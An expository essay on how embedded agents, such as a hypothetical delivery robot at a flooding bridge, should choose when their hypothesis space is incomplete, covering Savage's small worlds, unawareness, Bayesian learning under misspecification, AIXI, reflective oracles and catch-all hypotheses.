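# How an embedded agent should act when its hypotheses are incomplete

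## Choosing before all the possibilities are known

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what each of its options will lead to. In the standard treatment, the agent starts with a list of the ways the world might be, assigns a probability to each, and takes the option that does best on average. This assumes that the agent has a complete list. An agent that is a small part of the world cannot draw one up, but it often has to act anyway. What it should do then is a different problem from what it should believe, although the two are easy to confuse.

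### The terms, and a robot at a bridge

An *option* is something the agent can do. A *hypothesis* is a description of the world to which the agent can give a probability, and the agent's *hypothesis space* is the set of all its hypotheses. An *outcome* is what happens if the agent takes a given option and a given hypothesis is true. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and multiplying every utility by four and adding one would not change any choice.

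Philosophers call an agent's degree of confidence in a hypothesis its *credence*. The credences it holds before some piece of evidence comes in are its *prior*. The *expected utility* of an option *a* is then the average of its utilities, with each one weighted by the credence in the hypothesis that would produce it:

EU(*a*) = P(*h*₁) × u(*a*, *h*₁) + P(*h*₂) × u(*a*, *h*₂) + … + P(*h*ₙ) × u(*a*, *h*ₙ)

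Here P(*h*) is the credence in hypothesis *h*, and u(*a*, *h*) is the utility of taking *a* if *h* is true. This form of the formula assumes that the choice does not affect which hypothesis is true. The orthodox rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a bridge as the water is rising. It can cross, take a longer road, or stay where it is. It has two hypotheses, and gives credence 0.8 to the bridge being sound and 0.2 to the bridge being weak.

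| Option | Bridge sound | Bridge weak | Something unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 100 | −50 | −100 |
| Detour | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Stay | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The third column is a possibility stipulated for the reader. None of the robot's hypotheses corresponds to it, and the robot doesn't know its probability or payoffs. For example, a log jam upstream might be about to burst, which would sweep away the bridge and flood part of the longer road, but the details don't matter.

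Over the robot's two hypotheses, crossing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70. The detour is worth 60 and staying is worth 30, so plain expected utility sends the robot over the bridge. The margin is not large, since crossing beats the detour only while the credence in a sound bridge is above 11/15, or about 0.73. The robot has made no mistake given its two hypotheses. But its credences in them add up to one, so it cannot take into account the third column, where the order of the three options is reversed.

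### Small worlds

Savage, the statistician who gave the theory its best-known axioms, admitted early on that such tables leave things out. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defined a state of the world as a description that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states, good or rotten, and three acts, the table has six entries.

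The cook may not know whether a single rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, so the entries may be uncertain too. Savage replied that the states can be split. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either spoils the omelet or doesn't, which gives four columns. He thought this repair works quite generally, and perhaps it does, but someone must think of the culinary question before a column can be split to account for it.

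Savage also saw that an agent who kept applying this repair would have to survey every policy it might follow for the rest of its life, against every state the world might be in, and settle on one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Instead, they cut out a *small world* and compare their options only within it. Savage forms a small world from a larger one by neglecting distinctions between states. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg among them needs two states, each covering 2,048 states of the full dozen. Every state of the larger world still falls under some state of the smaller one.

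Savage could not say how to choose a small world; he took it to be a matter of judgment and experience. He did notice that even a careful simplification can go wrong. For example, the value of a convertible to a man deciding whether to buy one depends on whether he will get his holiday somewhere warm, so an entry that looks definite in a small table is a gamble in the larger one. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities, because they are weighted by how much the prizes matter in each event. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that the prize in a bet is an umbrella worth 3 in rain and 1 otherwise. On Savage's formula, a bettor who treats the umbrella as one fixed prize will bet as though the probability of rain were 0.75. Savage believed there was only a remote risk that this would mislead anyone, but he admitted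 that he had no workable test for it.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, interprets Savage's caution more strongly. The axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent with one another. On Binmore's reading, the agent achieves this by considering in advance everything it might later learn and adjusting its snap judgments until they fit together. This is possible only in a small world. In science, nobody can guess which possibilities future researchers will take seriously, so the agent cannot begin this process, and Binmore criticizes economists who apply the theory there anyway. Savage gave a simpler reason for his caution, that no human being could carry out the task, but it supports the same conclusion.

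### An agent inside its world

Savage's difficulty was with the limits of human planners. Work on artificial agents has since given it a more structural form. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the theory of such agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the environment she is trying to change, with no clearly defined channel between her and it. She is smaller than the environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. An *embedded agent* is an agent in Emmy's position.

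AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model, gives a worked-out theory for Alexei. It weighs every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so the model describes an agent bigger than any of the worlds it considers, which Emmy cannot be.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a companion essay, gives a reason why more memory would not help. A full model of the world would have to contain a full model of the agent, including the model the agent is using, and an agent cannot fit inside its own memory. The problem is harder when other people react to the model. The essay imagines someone who must map the final route of an unfinished road while the builders, who will see the map, intend to prove it wrong. No amount of storage would make the map accurate, because the builders would choose a different route from the one it showed.

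*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis space with a probability above zero. It fails for Emmy, and theorists call this failure *misspecification*. A small agent has no complete true hypothesis, but a rough list like the robot's may still include every column it needs, because a statement such as "The bridge is sound" can be true without being a complete description of anything. Whether a column is missing depends on the kind of gap.

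### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes the world is too large to represent in full. "Bridge weak" covers many arrangements of rust and loose bolts, and the −50 under it has to stand for all of them. This is Savage's kind of neglect. The robot's designers may know that they have lumped different cases together, and where this matters they can, up to a point, describe the cases more finely.

Never having thought of a possibility is a different situation, usually called *unawareness*. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. In their example, a conservationist wants to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, and can either release a moth that may eat it or keep pulling it up by hand. She gives a credence of 0.9 to the moth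 eating the cactus and 0.1 to it failing to, but it does not occur to her that the moth might take to native plants and become a pest itself. Unawareness need not lead to a bad choice. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who made the decision did not consider the climate. Steele and Stefánsson think the decision was arguably right, although those people lacked one of the best reasons for it.

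*Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) distinguishes this case from Savage's. Savage's planner neglects distinctions, whereas Modica's is unaware of them and at most suspects that something relevant is missing. The robot's table also differs from Savage's small world, in which every state of the larger world falls under some column. The burst log jam falls under neither "sound" nor "weak", given what the robot means by those words and the payoffs it has attached to them.

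An agent can also be uncertain because it hasn't worked out the consequences of what it knows. The robot might have the engineer's drawings and an exact reading of the current, which together imply that the bridge will fail, but not have the hour it needs to do the calculation. MIRI calls this *logical uncertainty*. An agent could know the true physics of its world and its exact starting conditions and still be unsure of most of what they imply. Standard theory doesn't allow for this. Savage remarked that his ideal person cannot be uncertain about the digits of π, since logic alone determines them. The robot needs more time to compute. Looking at the river again would not help, because it already has the facts.

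These cases overlap. Under Steele and Stefánsson's broad definition, a danger the robot could have found by thinking longer counts as one it was unaware of. The distinction is still worth keeping because the cases differ in what would fill the gap in the agent's hypotheses and in how likely the agent is to know that the gap exists.

### Having to choose

The robot still faces the problem if it does nothing, because "Stay" is a row in the table like the others, with a payoff of 30. If the robot stands there thinking, it gets that row. The conservationist is in the same position, since her alternative to the moth is the status quo, in which the cactus thrives. Waiting for more evidence is also an option when there is time, but it has drawbacks too. Savage advised looking before leaping, provided the looking does not take unreasonably long.

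An agent can thus be forced to choose between two options without being forced to judge which is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that a rational agent may have no view on which of two options is better. Economists, however, often infer preferences from behaviour, and by that standard an agent ranks any two options it has to choose between, whatever it thinks of them. The robot may have no settled opinion on whether crossing is better than the detour, but when the water reaches its wheels it will still be on the bridge, on the road or on the bank.

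*Updating*, or conditioning, takes a belief state and some evidence and returns a new belief state, with probability shifted among the listed hypotheses. Choosing takes a belief state, however defective, and must return an option now. An update can leave the agent with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and later evidence may correct them, though how far depends on conditions such as realizability. The robot can't split its action in the same proportions, because it either crosses the bridge or doesn't.

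So even a perfect rule for updating would not solve the robot's problem. Given its two hypotheses, the robot's credences may be exactly what its evidence warrants, but neither hypothesis covers the log jam. The robot chooses an action by calculating expected utility from those credences, and the 70 it gets for crossing doesn't indicate whether its list of hypotheses is complete.

There are four main proposals for how to choose when some possibilities are unknown. The most conservative is to keep maximizing expected utility but reserve some probability for possibilities the agent hasn't listed. The second is to replace the single probability distribution with a set of them and pick the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. The third is to judge the agent's decision procedure by its record over a long run of cases, rather than judging each choice. The fourth, which some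 philosophers favor, is to suspend judgment where the agent has no grounds for a probability and choose on some other basis.

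## What updating on a fixed set of hypotheses can and cannot guarantee

An incomplete list of hypotheses would matter less if experience reliably made up for it. The robot might misjudge a few bridges, learn from them, and end up with probabilities good enough to act on. Statisticians and economists have worked out fairly precisely when learning produces such probabilities, and most of their results depend on whether the list includes the true hypothesis.

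### Bayes' rule at the bridge

When evidence *e* arrives, an agent that follows Bayes' rule changes its credence in a hypothesis *h* to

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e*)

Here P(*e* | *h*) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if *h* is true. P(*e*) is the overall probability the agent gave the evidence, which it gets by adding up P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*) for every hypothesis on its list. The new credences are the agent's *posterior*.

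Suppose the bridge creaks, and the robot expects a creak with probability 0.1 from a sound bridge and 0.6 from a weak one. The two products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which add up to 0.20. The robot's credence in a sound bridge falls from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4. Crossing is now worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−50) = 10, so the robot takes the detour.

Now suppose that the bridge is silent but the river suddenly stops rising. A log jam upstream could be holding the water back, and anyone who had thought of that would keep off the bridge, but the robot hasn't. The condition of the bridge doesn't affect the level of the river, so the robot gives the observation the same small probability under both hypotheses, say 0.05. Its credence in a sound bridge stays at 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.05 = 0.8. The robot has learned nothing from an observation it thought very unlikely. Dividing by P(*e*) cancels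 any factor the likelihoods share, so only their ratio affects the posterior, which doesn't show that every hypothesis predicted the observation poorly.

If the robot had listed the log jam but given it a credence of zero, the product of that credence and the likelihood would have been zero whatever the likelihood was. For an unlisted hypothesis, the robot computes no product at all. Updating only redistributes credence among listed hypotheses that already have some. Adding a hypothesis is a separate operation that Bayes' rule does not describe.

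### When forecasts converge on the truth

If the list includes the truth, updating comes with a strong guarantee, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. Let Q be the true probability distribution over endless sequences of observations, and let P be the agent's own distribution, averaged over its hypotheses. The theorem assumes that P gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under Q, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Under this assumption, the agent's forecast of the whole future converges to the true forecast with probability one. This means that even the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event shrinks to zero.

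Realizability is enough to satisfy the assumption. If the agent gives the true hypothesis a credence of *w*, where *w* is above zero, then it gives every event at least *w* times its true probability, so it never gives zero probability to an event that could really happen with positive probability. This holds even if *w* is one in a million, and even if the world changes over time. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the result covers worlds containing other agents who are also learning, provided that the true world is among the hypotheses.

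However, the theorem puts no limit on how long merging takes. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially gives heads a probability of 1/9, and the other 8/9. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about 0.64 and 0.65, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. In a second simulation, with 80 coins whose biases were drawn from the first observer's prior, this distance was still at least 0.30 for about a third of the coins after 2,000 tosses. It fell most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, which the second observer had nearly ruled out at the start.

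Two observers who are each certain of a different hypothesis never converge, because updating cannot raise a probability of zero. If one is certain that a coin's bias is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75, their forecasts for the next toss stay 0.45 apart however many tosses they see.

An agent can also fail the assumption more mildly, by spreading its credence smoothly over every bias between 0 and 1 so that each exact value has probability zero. As QuantEcon explains, this agent's forecast of the whole future never merges with the truth, because it gives no probability to the event that the share of heads tends to exactly 0.65. Its forecast for the next toss still converges to 0.65. So an agent can do well without the exact truth on its list if it has hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth. The robot doesn't meet this condition, because neither of its two columns is close to a log jam.

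### The closest hypothesis on the list

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens to the posterior when the truth is missing. He showed that, under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. These are the ones closest to the truth, where closeness means a small *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution *q* and a hypothesis *h*, the divergence is

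D(*q*, *h*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × ln[*q*(*x*) / *h*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations *x*. It is the average amount, per observation, by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the probability that *h* gives. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that its probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.7, and gives them equal credence, but the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.7 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds for 0.7 are about 800,000 to 1. The same result follows from how far each hypothesis diverges from the truth. The divergence of 0.2 is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223, and the same formula gives about 0.087 for 0.7. Over 100 flips, the difference adds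 up to 100 × (0.223 − 0.087) = 13.6, and *e* to the power 13.6 is roughly 800,000.

Chance can delay this. About one time in ten, 100 tosses of a fair coin produce 43 heads or fewer, which favors 0.2. After 1,000 tosses, the probability that the result favors 0.2 is below one in ten thousand.

Suppose someone now offers the agent a bet that pays 1 if the next toss is heads. The agent values the bet at almost 0.70 and will pay 0.60 for it, although its true expected value is 0.50. Each time it buys the bet, it expects to gain about 0.10 but loses 0.10 on average, however many times it plays. The losses do not help it learn, because it has already counted each one as a tail, and an even mixture of heads and tails is what led it to 0.7.

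An agent convinced that the probability of heads is 0.2 would have refused the bet. Although 0.2 is much further from the truth than 0.7, it leads to the right choice here because the bet is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 0.60. The same agent would overpay for a bet on tails. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis forecasts and does not depend on the agent's payoffs, so Berk's result does not imply that the surviving hypothesis is the best one to act on.

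If the agent's list again includes the true bias, 0.5, with a credence of one in a million, and 0.2 and 0.7 share the rest equally, the credence in 0.5 typically catches up with the credence in 0.7 after about 150 tosses. After 300, it is more than 450,000 times as large. The tiny prior delays the agent by a couple of hundred tosses, but if the true bias were missing from the list, the agent would keep losing money on every bet it took.

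The posterior need not settle when two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the agent lists 0.3 and 0.7, and the coin is again fair. The odds then depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. A lead of ten either way is ordinary in 100 tosses, and it gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for 0.7 if heads are ahead, or for 0.3 if tails are. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the agent will repeatedly go from being almost certain of one bias to being almost certain of the other. Berk had already shown by an example that the posterior may fail to converge in any sense.

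Later work has extended his result to much richer models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that the posterior gathers near the closest points that the prior gives weight to, and described how fast it does so. This requires more than the usual assumption that the prior puts some weight near the closest point, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show with examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

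In all of these cases, a fixed chance process generates the observations, so each hypothesis is a fixed distance from that process. Without such a process, the closest hypothesis may not even be well defined. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers an agent that believes it is watching a coin with some fixed bias and starts by treating all biases as equally likely. Its forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession: after *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast tends to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do.

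Gelb then changes the sequence to one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven tosses and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or about 0.67. Eight tails follow, and its forecast drops to 6/17, or about 0.35. After the next 16 heads, it is back at 0.67. At the end of every run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it takes about a third of the new run to get back to 1/2. In a run of 1,024 heads, it considers tails more likely for the first 341 tosses. These stretches get longer without limit, so more data never fixes the problem, even though the sequence follows a simple rule.

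### Why good forecasts do not secure good choices

One guarantee holds even when the true hypothesis is not on the agent's list. Suppose a forecaster's score is the sum of −ln(*p*) over its observations, where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually happened, so that lower scores are better. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a Bayesian agent's total score never exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by more than ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior credence in that hypothesis. This is because the agent's probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, which is at least *w* times the probability from any one of them. The agent with the biases 0.2 and 0.7 can therefore score worse than the hypothesis 0.7 by at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many tosses it sees. But the hypothesis 0.7 itself scores worse than the truth by 0.087 per toss on average, and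 that gap grows without limit.

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, extends this guarantee about as far as possible. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be generating its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards the programs that its experience contradicts and plans with the rest. In the long run, its forecasts are almost as good as those of any predictor that a computer could run, even if the world itself is not computable.

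No comparable result covers AIXI's actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe two theorems on how well AIXI acts, and both assume realizability. In the first, AIXI earns the highest possible expected reward if its environment is drawn from its prior. This is nearly true by definition. The second covers a modified AIXI that sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by posterior probability, and acts on it. This agent eventually behaves optimally in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could produce. According to Demski and Garrabrant, nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability.

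Guarantees are easier to prove for forecasts than for actions, because two forecasters can be scored on the same data, while two agents that act differently see different data. Suppose that the robot makes its delivery every day, the bridge is sound, and nothing is missing from the robot's table. If its credence in a sound bridge starts at 0.6, then crossing has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40, so it takes the detour, which is worth 60. It gets exactly the 60 it predicted, so it has no reason to change its credence. It therefore takes the detour every day, and although its forecasts are always correct, it gets 40 less each day than it would by crossing.

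A robot that planned even one day ahead would try the bridge once, because it would expect to gain slightly more from what it might learn than it would lose by trying. But if the robot believed that a weak bridge would destroy it, it would not take the risk and would never find out that the bridge was sound. Following earlier work on AIXI, Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. They prove that for any environment and any fixed behavior of the agents in it, there are beliefs that make this behavior look optimal to each agent and that nothing the agent sees will contradict. The proof covers agents whose hypotheses include the truth. The convergence theorem does not rule out such beliefs, because it applies only to what happens while the agent keeps to its policy. As Gelb notes, the agent can still be wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

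When none of an agent's hypotheses is true and its actions affect the data it sees, the hypothesis that fits best depends on what it does. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable state for such agents. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest fit, among those it considers possible, to the data that the agents' strategies produce. The ordinary Nash equilibrium is a special case in which every agent's model is correct.

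The bridge example shows why such a state may be hard to reach. Suppose the robot assumes that the bridge is either permanently sound or permanently weak, when in fact the robot's weight loosens the bolts and a repair crew tightens them whenever it stays away. If the robot crosses every day, the bridge starts to shake. This fits "weak" best, so the robot switches to the detour. After that it sees a steady bridge from the road each day, which fits "sound", and it goes back to crossing. Neither habit is an equilibrium, because each produces evidence for switching to the other. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* derives its stable states from a theory of how people learn. But *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that Berk's result describes beliefs once behavior has settled, and cannot establish whether behavior will settle.

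### Why an embedded agent should expect misspecification

An embedded agent has reasons to doubt that the truth is among its hypotheses. The first section gave one based on size, that an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it. Gelb makes a similar argument about computation, that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computing power than the agent has. She calls this *irreflexivity*. For this reason, an agent that wants to modify itself must rely on an imperfect model of itself, and at least some of the models that agents have of one another will also be imperfect. If one agent, Omega, models another, Bob, perfectly, then Bob's model of Omega must have gaps, because a complete one would include a complete model of Bob himself.

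A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning does not always require an agent to run its hypotheses. The reader imagined a learner who sees networks of points, with a number attached to each network. The number is either the size of the largest group in which every point is joined to every other, or the size of the largest group in which no two points are joined. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But if the learner can choose which network to ask about, it can submit one in which all *n* points are joined to each other. The answer will be *n* under the first rule and 1 under the second, so the learner can tell which rule is being used.

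The example does show that a hypothesis can be too hard to compute and still be easy to identify. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that any list one could write down in practice is unlikely both to be learnable and to contain an exact description of the universe. An agent that has to act faces a further difficulty, because even after learning which rule is true, it can't work out the number for most large networks, so it couldn't calculate the value of a choice that depended on that number.

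Other agents create a problem that more computing power does not obviously solve. Meulemans and colleagues describe two players who each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Each player works out its best response to its own list, but that response may not be on the other player's list. Adding it changes the other player's list and perhaps that player's best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list. Adding policies one at a time may never end. The players need lists that already include the best responses to those lists.

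AIXI's list does not have this property. It covers environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the right value. This includes every world that a computer could simulate. AIXI's own behavior is too hard to compute to be approximated this way, so a world with a second AIXI in it is not among AIXI's hypotheses, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

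Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out how much harm this does. AIXI normally treats its actions as coming from outside the world. Their paper studies the most direct way to embed it, a variant called *joint AIXI*, which treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail but had not proved it.

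Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI can fail to learn what may be the simplest possible environment, where the agent outputs a bit and the environment sends the same bit back. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reply will match, even though every previous reply has. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem, because it gives positive weight to a separate hypothesis that the reply copies the action. Joint AIXI's hypotheses have to account for the actions as well, and actions that no program could have generated disrupt what it learns about the replies.

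This is limited evidence against joint AIXI, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They did find a partial remedy. The universal prior's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If they are rescaled to add up to one, joint AIXI's predictions converge in every deterministic environment on its list, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

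### Putting the truth back on the list

A *reflective oracle* solves the problem of self-reference, at least in principle. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Ordinarily, it can't answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to remove this limitation. A reflective oracle can answer whether a machine's probability of outputting 1 is greater than some number, even if the machine consults the same oracle while it runs.

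A reflective oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer either way would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle was allowed to answer at random.

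An AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it or others like it, and realizability holds again. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later showed that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though it may never be possible to tell that it has. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, because it may offer a way to approximate the agent with a program that one could stop at any time for its current best guess. They think the approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unbounded computing power.

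Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Each hypothesis is a whole universe with the agent in it. They call the framework embedded universal predictive intelligence, and they prove that the list of hypotheses can contain every computable universe as well as universes inhabited by agents who reason with that same list. One proof uses reflective oracles, and the other uses a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*. This is an oracle for the agent's own predictions. Given the past, it gives the probability of the next symbol according to a mixture of machines that can all consult the oracle.

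A reflective oracle may assign an arbitrary output to a machine that never halts, whereas the inductor excludes such machines. But agents that use the inductor must all start from the same prior, while agents that use a reflective oracle can have different priors. With either device, the agents' forecasts of themselves and one another converge on the truth. This doesn't make their choices safer, because an agent can keep dogmatic beliefs about actions it hasn't tried even when its hypotheses include the true one.

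These constructions weaken one argument for expecting misspecification by showing that being part of the world, and sharing it with similar agents, does not by itself make realizability impossible. They do not address the argument from size, because they give the agent resources that no physical machine has. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a model nobody could run may help explain the ones people can run, but they object that unlimited processing power removes part of the problem. An agent with that power also knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it never faces the robot's difficulty of having the engineer's drawings but not the hour it needs to work out whether the bridge will stand.

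## Expected utility with probability reserved for the unlisted

An agent that suspects its list of hypotheses is incomplete can add the hypothesis that none of them is true, which philosophers call a *catch-all*. The robot adds the hypothesis that neither "Bridge sound" nor "Bridge weak" is true, gives it some credence, and maximizes expected utility as before. This lets the robot take the table's third column into account, even though it still doesn't know what the column contains.

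### The case for a single probability function

Orthodox Bayesians hold that an agent's credences should obey the laws of probability, however little the agent has to base them on. Their best-known argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the robot keeps its credences of 0.8 and 0.2 and adds 0.05 for the catch-all. If it will pay a price equal to its credence in a hypothesis for a bet that returns 1 when the hypothesis is true, it will buy bets on all three for 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 1.05. Exactly one bet pays out, so the robot loses 0.05 whatever happens to the bridge. To avoid this, it has to take the catch-all's credence from the other two hypotheses. Other arguments, which don't involve money, show that for any credences that break these laws, there is a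 set of credences that obeys them and is closer to the truth in every possible case.

If each outcome has a utility, a single probability function also gives each option one expected utility, so the robot can always rank its options before the water arrives.

The robot could decline to give the catch-all a credence, but it would still have to act, and an observer could work out which credences would have justified its choice. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, pointed out that leaving unforeseen events out of an analysis amounts to assuming that every option would be worth the same if one of those events occurred, unless they have zero probability. For the robot, this would mean assuming that a flood is no worse on the bridge than on the bank. If the robot's designers reject that assumption, a rough guess seems better than relying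 on it.

### Where the verdict changes

Let *c* be the credence in the catch-all, and let V(*a*) be the expected utility of option *a* over the listed hypotheses alone. Then

EU(*a*) = (1 − *c*) × V(*a*) + *c* × u(*a*, none)

where u(*a*, none) is the value of the option if no listed hypothesis is true. The factor 1 − *c* shrinks the listed credences in the same proportion. With *c* = 0.05, they fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.76 and 0.19, so V(*a*) does not change.

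With the payoffs stipulated in the third column, crossing is worth 70 × (1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 70 − 170*c*. The detour is worth 60 × (1 − *c*) + 20*c* = 60 − 40*c*, and staying is worth 30 whatever *c* is. Crossing and the detour are equally good when 10 = 130*c*, so *c* = 1/13, or about 0.077. At a credence of 0.05, crossing is better, worth 61.5 compared with 58 for the detour. At 0.10, the detour is better, worth 56 compared with 53 for crossing. Staying is the best option only when *c* is above 0.75.

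However, the robot doesn't know that the missing payoffs are −100 and 20. To compare crossing with the detour, it needs only the gap between them, which is 120 here. If the gap is *g*, crossing is better when *c* is below 10/(10 + *g*). With a gap of 20, *c* must be below 1/3, and with a gap of 1,000, it must be below about 0.01. An observer who sees the robot cross therefore can't work out *c*. The observer can at most narrow down the combinations of *c* and *g*, and only if the robot is maximizing expected utility. Some philosophers therefore deny that an agent who acts as if it had a credence must have one, or that it ought to have one.

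Estimating *c* is a separate problem. Even with a perfect estimate, the robot would still need a value for outcomes it can't describe.

### A utility for consequences nobody can describe

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, derive such a value from an agent's preferences. They begin with sets of actions and known consequences, and add one abstract consequence, *x*, which stands for "none of the above". In their example, a patient can take an old drug or a new one, and the known consequences are success and failure. A state of the world specifies what each drug would do. Each drug has three possible results, including *x*, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. The patient can fully describe four of them. In the other five, at least one drug has an effect that nobody has thought of.

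Karni and Vierø require that someone could actually settle every bet the agent considers. A promise to deliver *x*, "none of the above", makes sense in a state where something new turns up, but not in a state where only known things happen, because there would be nothing to deliver. They therefore consider only preferences among acts that never deliver *x* in a state where only known things happen.

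Karni and Vierø then impose seven axioms. Most are versions of the usual conditions for expected utility, such as the condition that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't reverse the preference between them. The last axiom, separability, requires that how the agent ranks prospects in the states it can't fully describe doesn't depend on what it would get in the other states. They prove that an agent satisfies all seven axioms exactly when it acts as though it had a single probability distribution over all the states and a definite utility for *x*. They interpret this utility as the agent's fear of the unknown or excitement about it.

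Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds 60% of the time and has been used for so long that the patient expects no unforeseen effects from it. The new drug has a 10% chance of an unforeseen effect *x*, and if none occurs, it succeeds 70% of the time. The old drug is worth 0.6, and the new one is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × u(*x*) = 0.63 + 0.1 × u(*x*), where u(*x*) is the value the patient assigns to the unforeseen effect. The patient will take the new drug unless u(*x*) is below −0.3. An earlier model by the same economists left out *x*, so the new drug would be worth 0.7 and the model would predict that every patient takes it.

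A patient's choices can show that they have *x* in mind. For example, a patient might bet that the new drug is more likely to succeed than the old one, yet take the old one. If the patient considered only success and failure, taking a drug would be equivalent to betting on its success, and these choices would contradict each other. The choices make sense if the patient fears an unforeseen side effect and thinks the new drug is more likely to have one.

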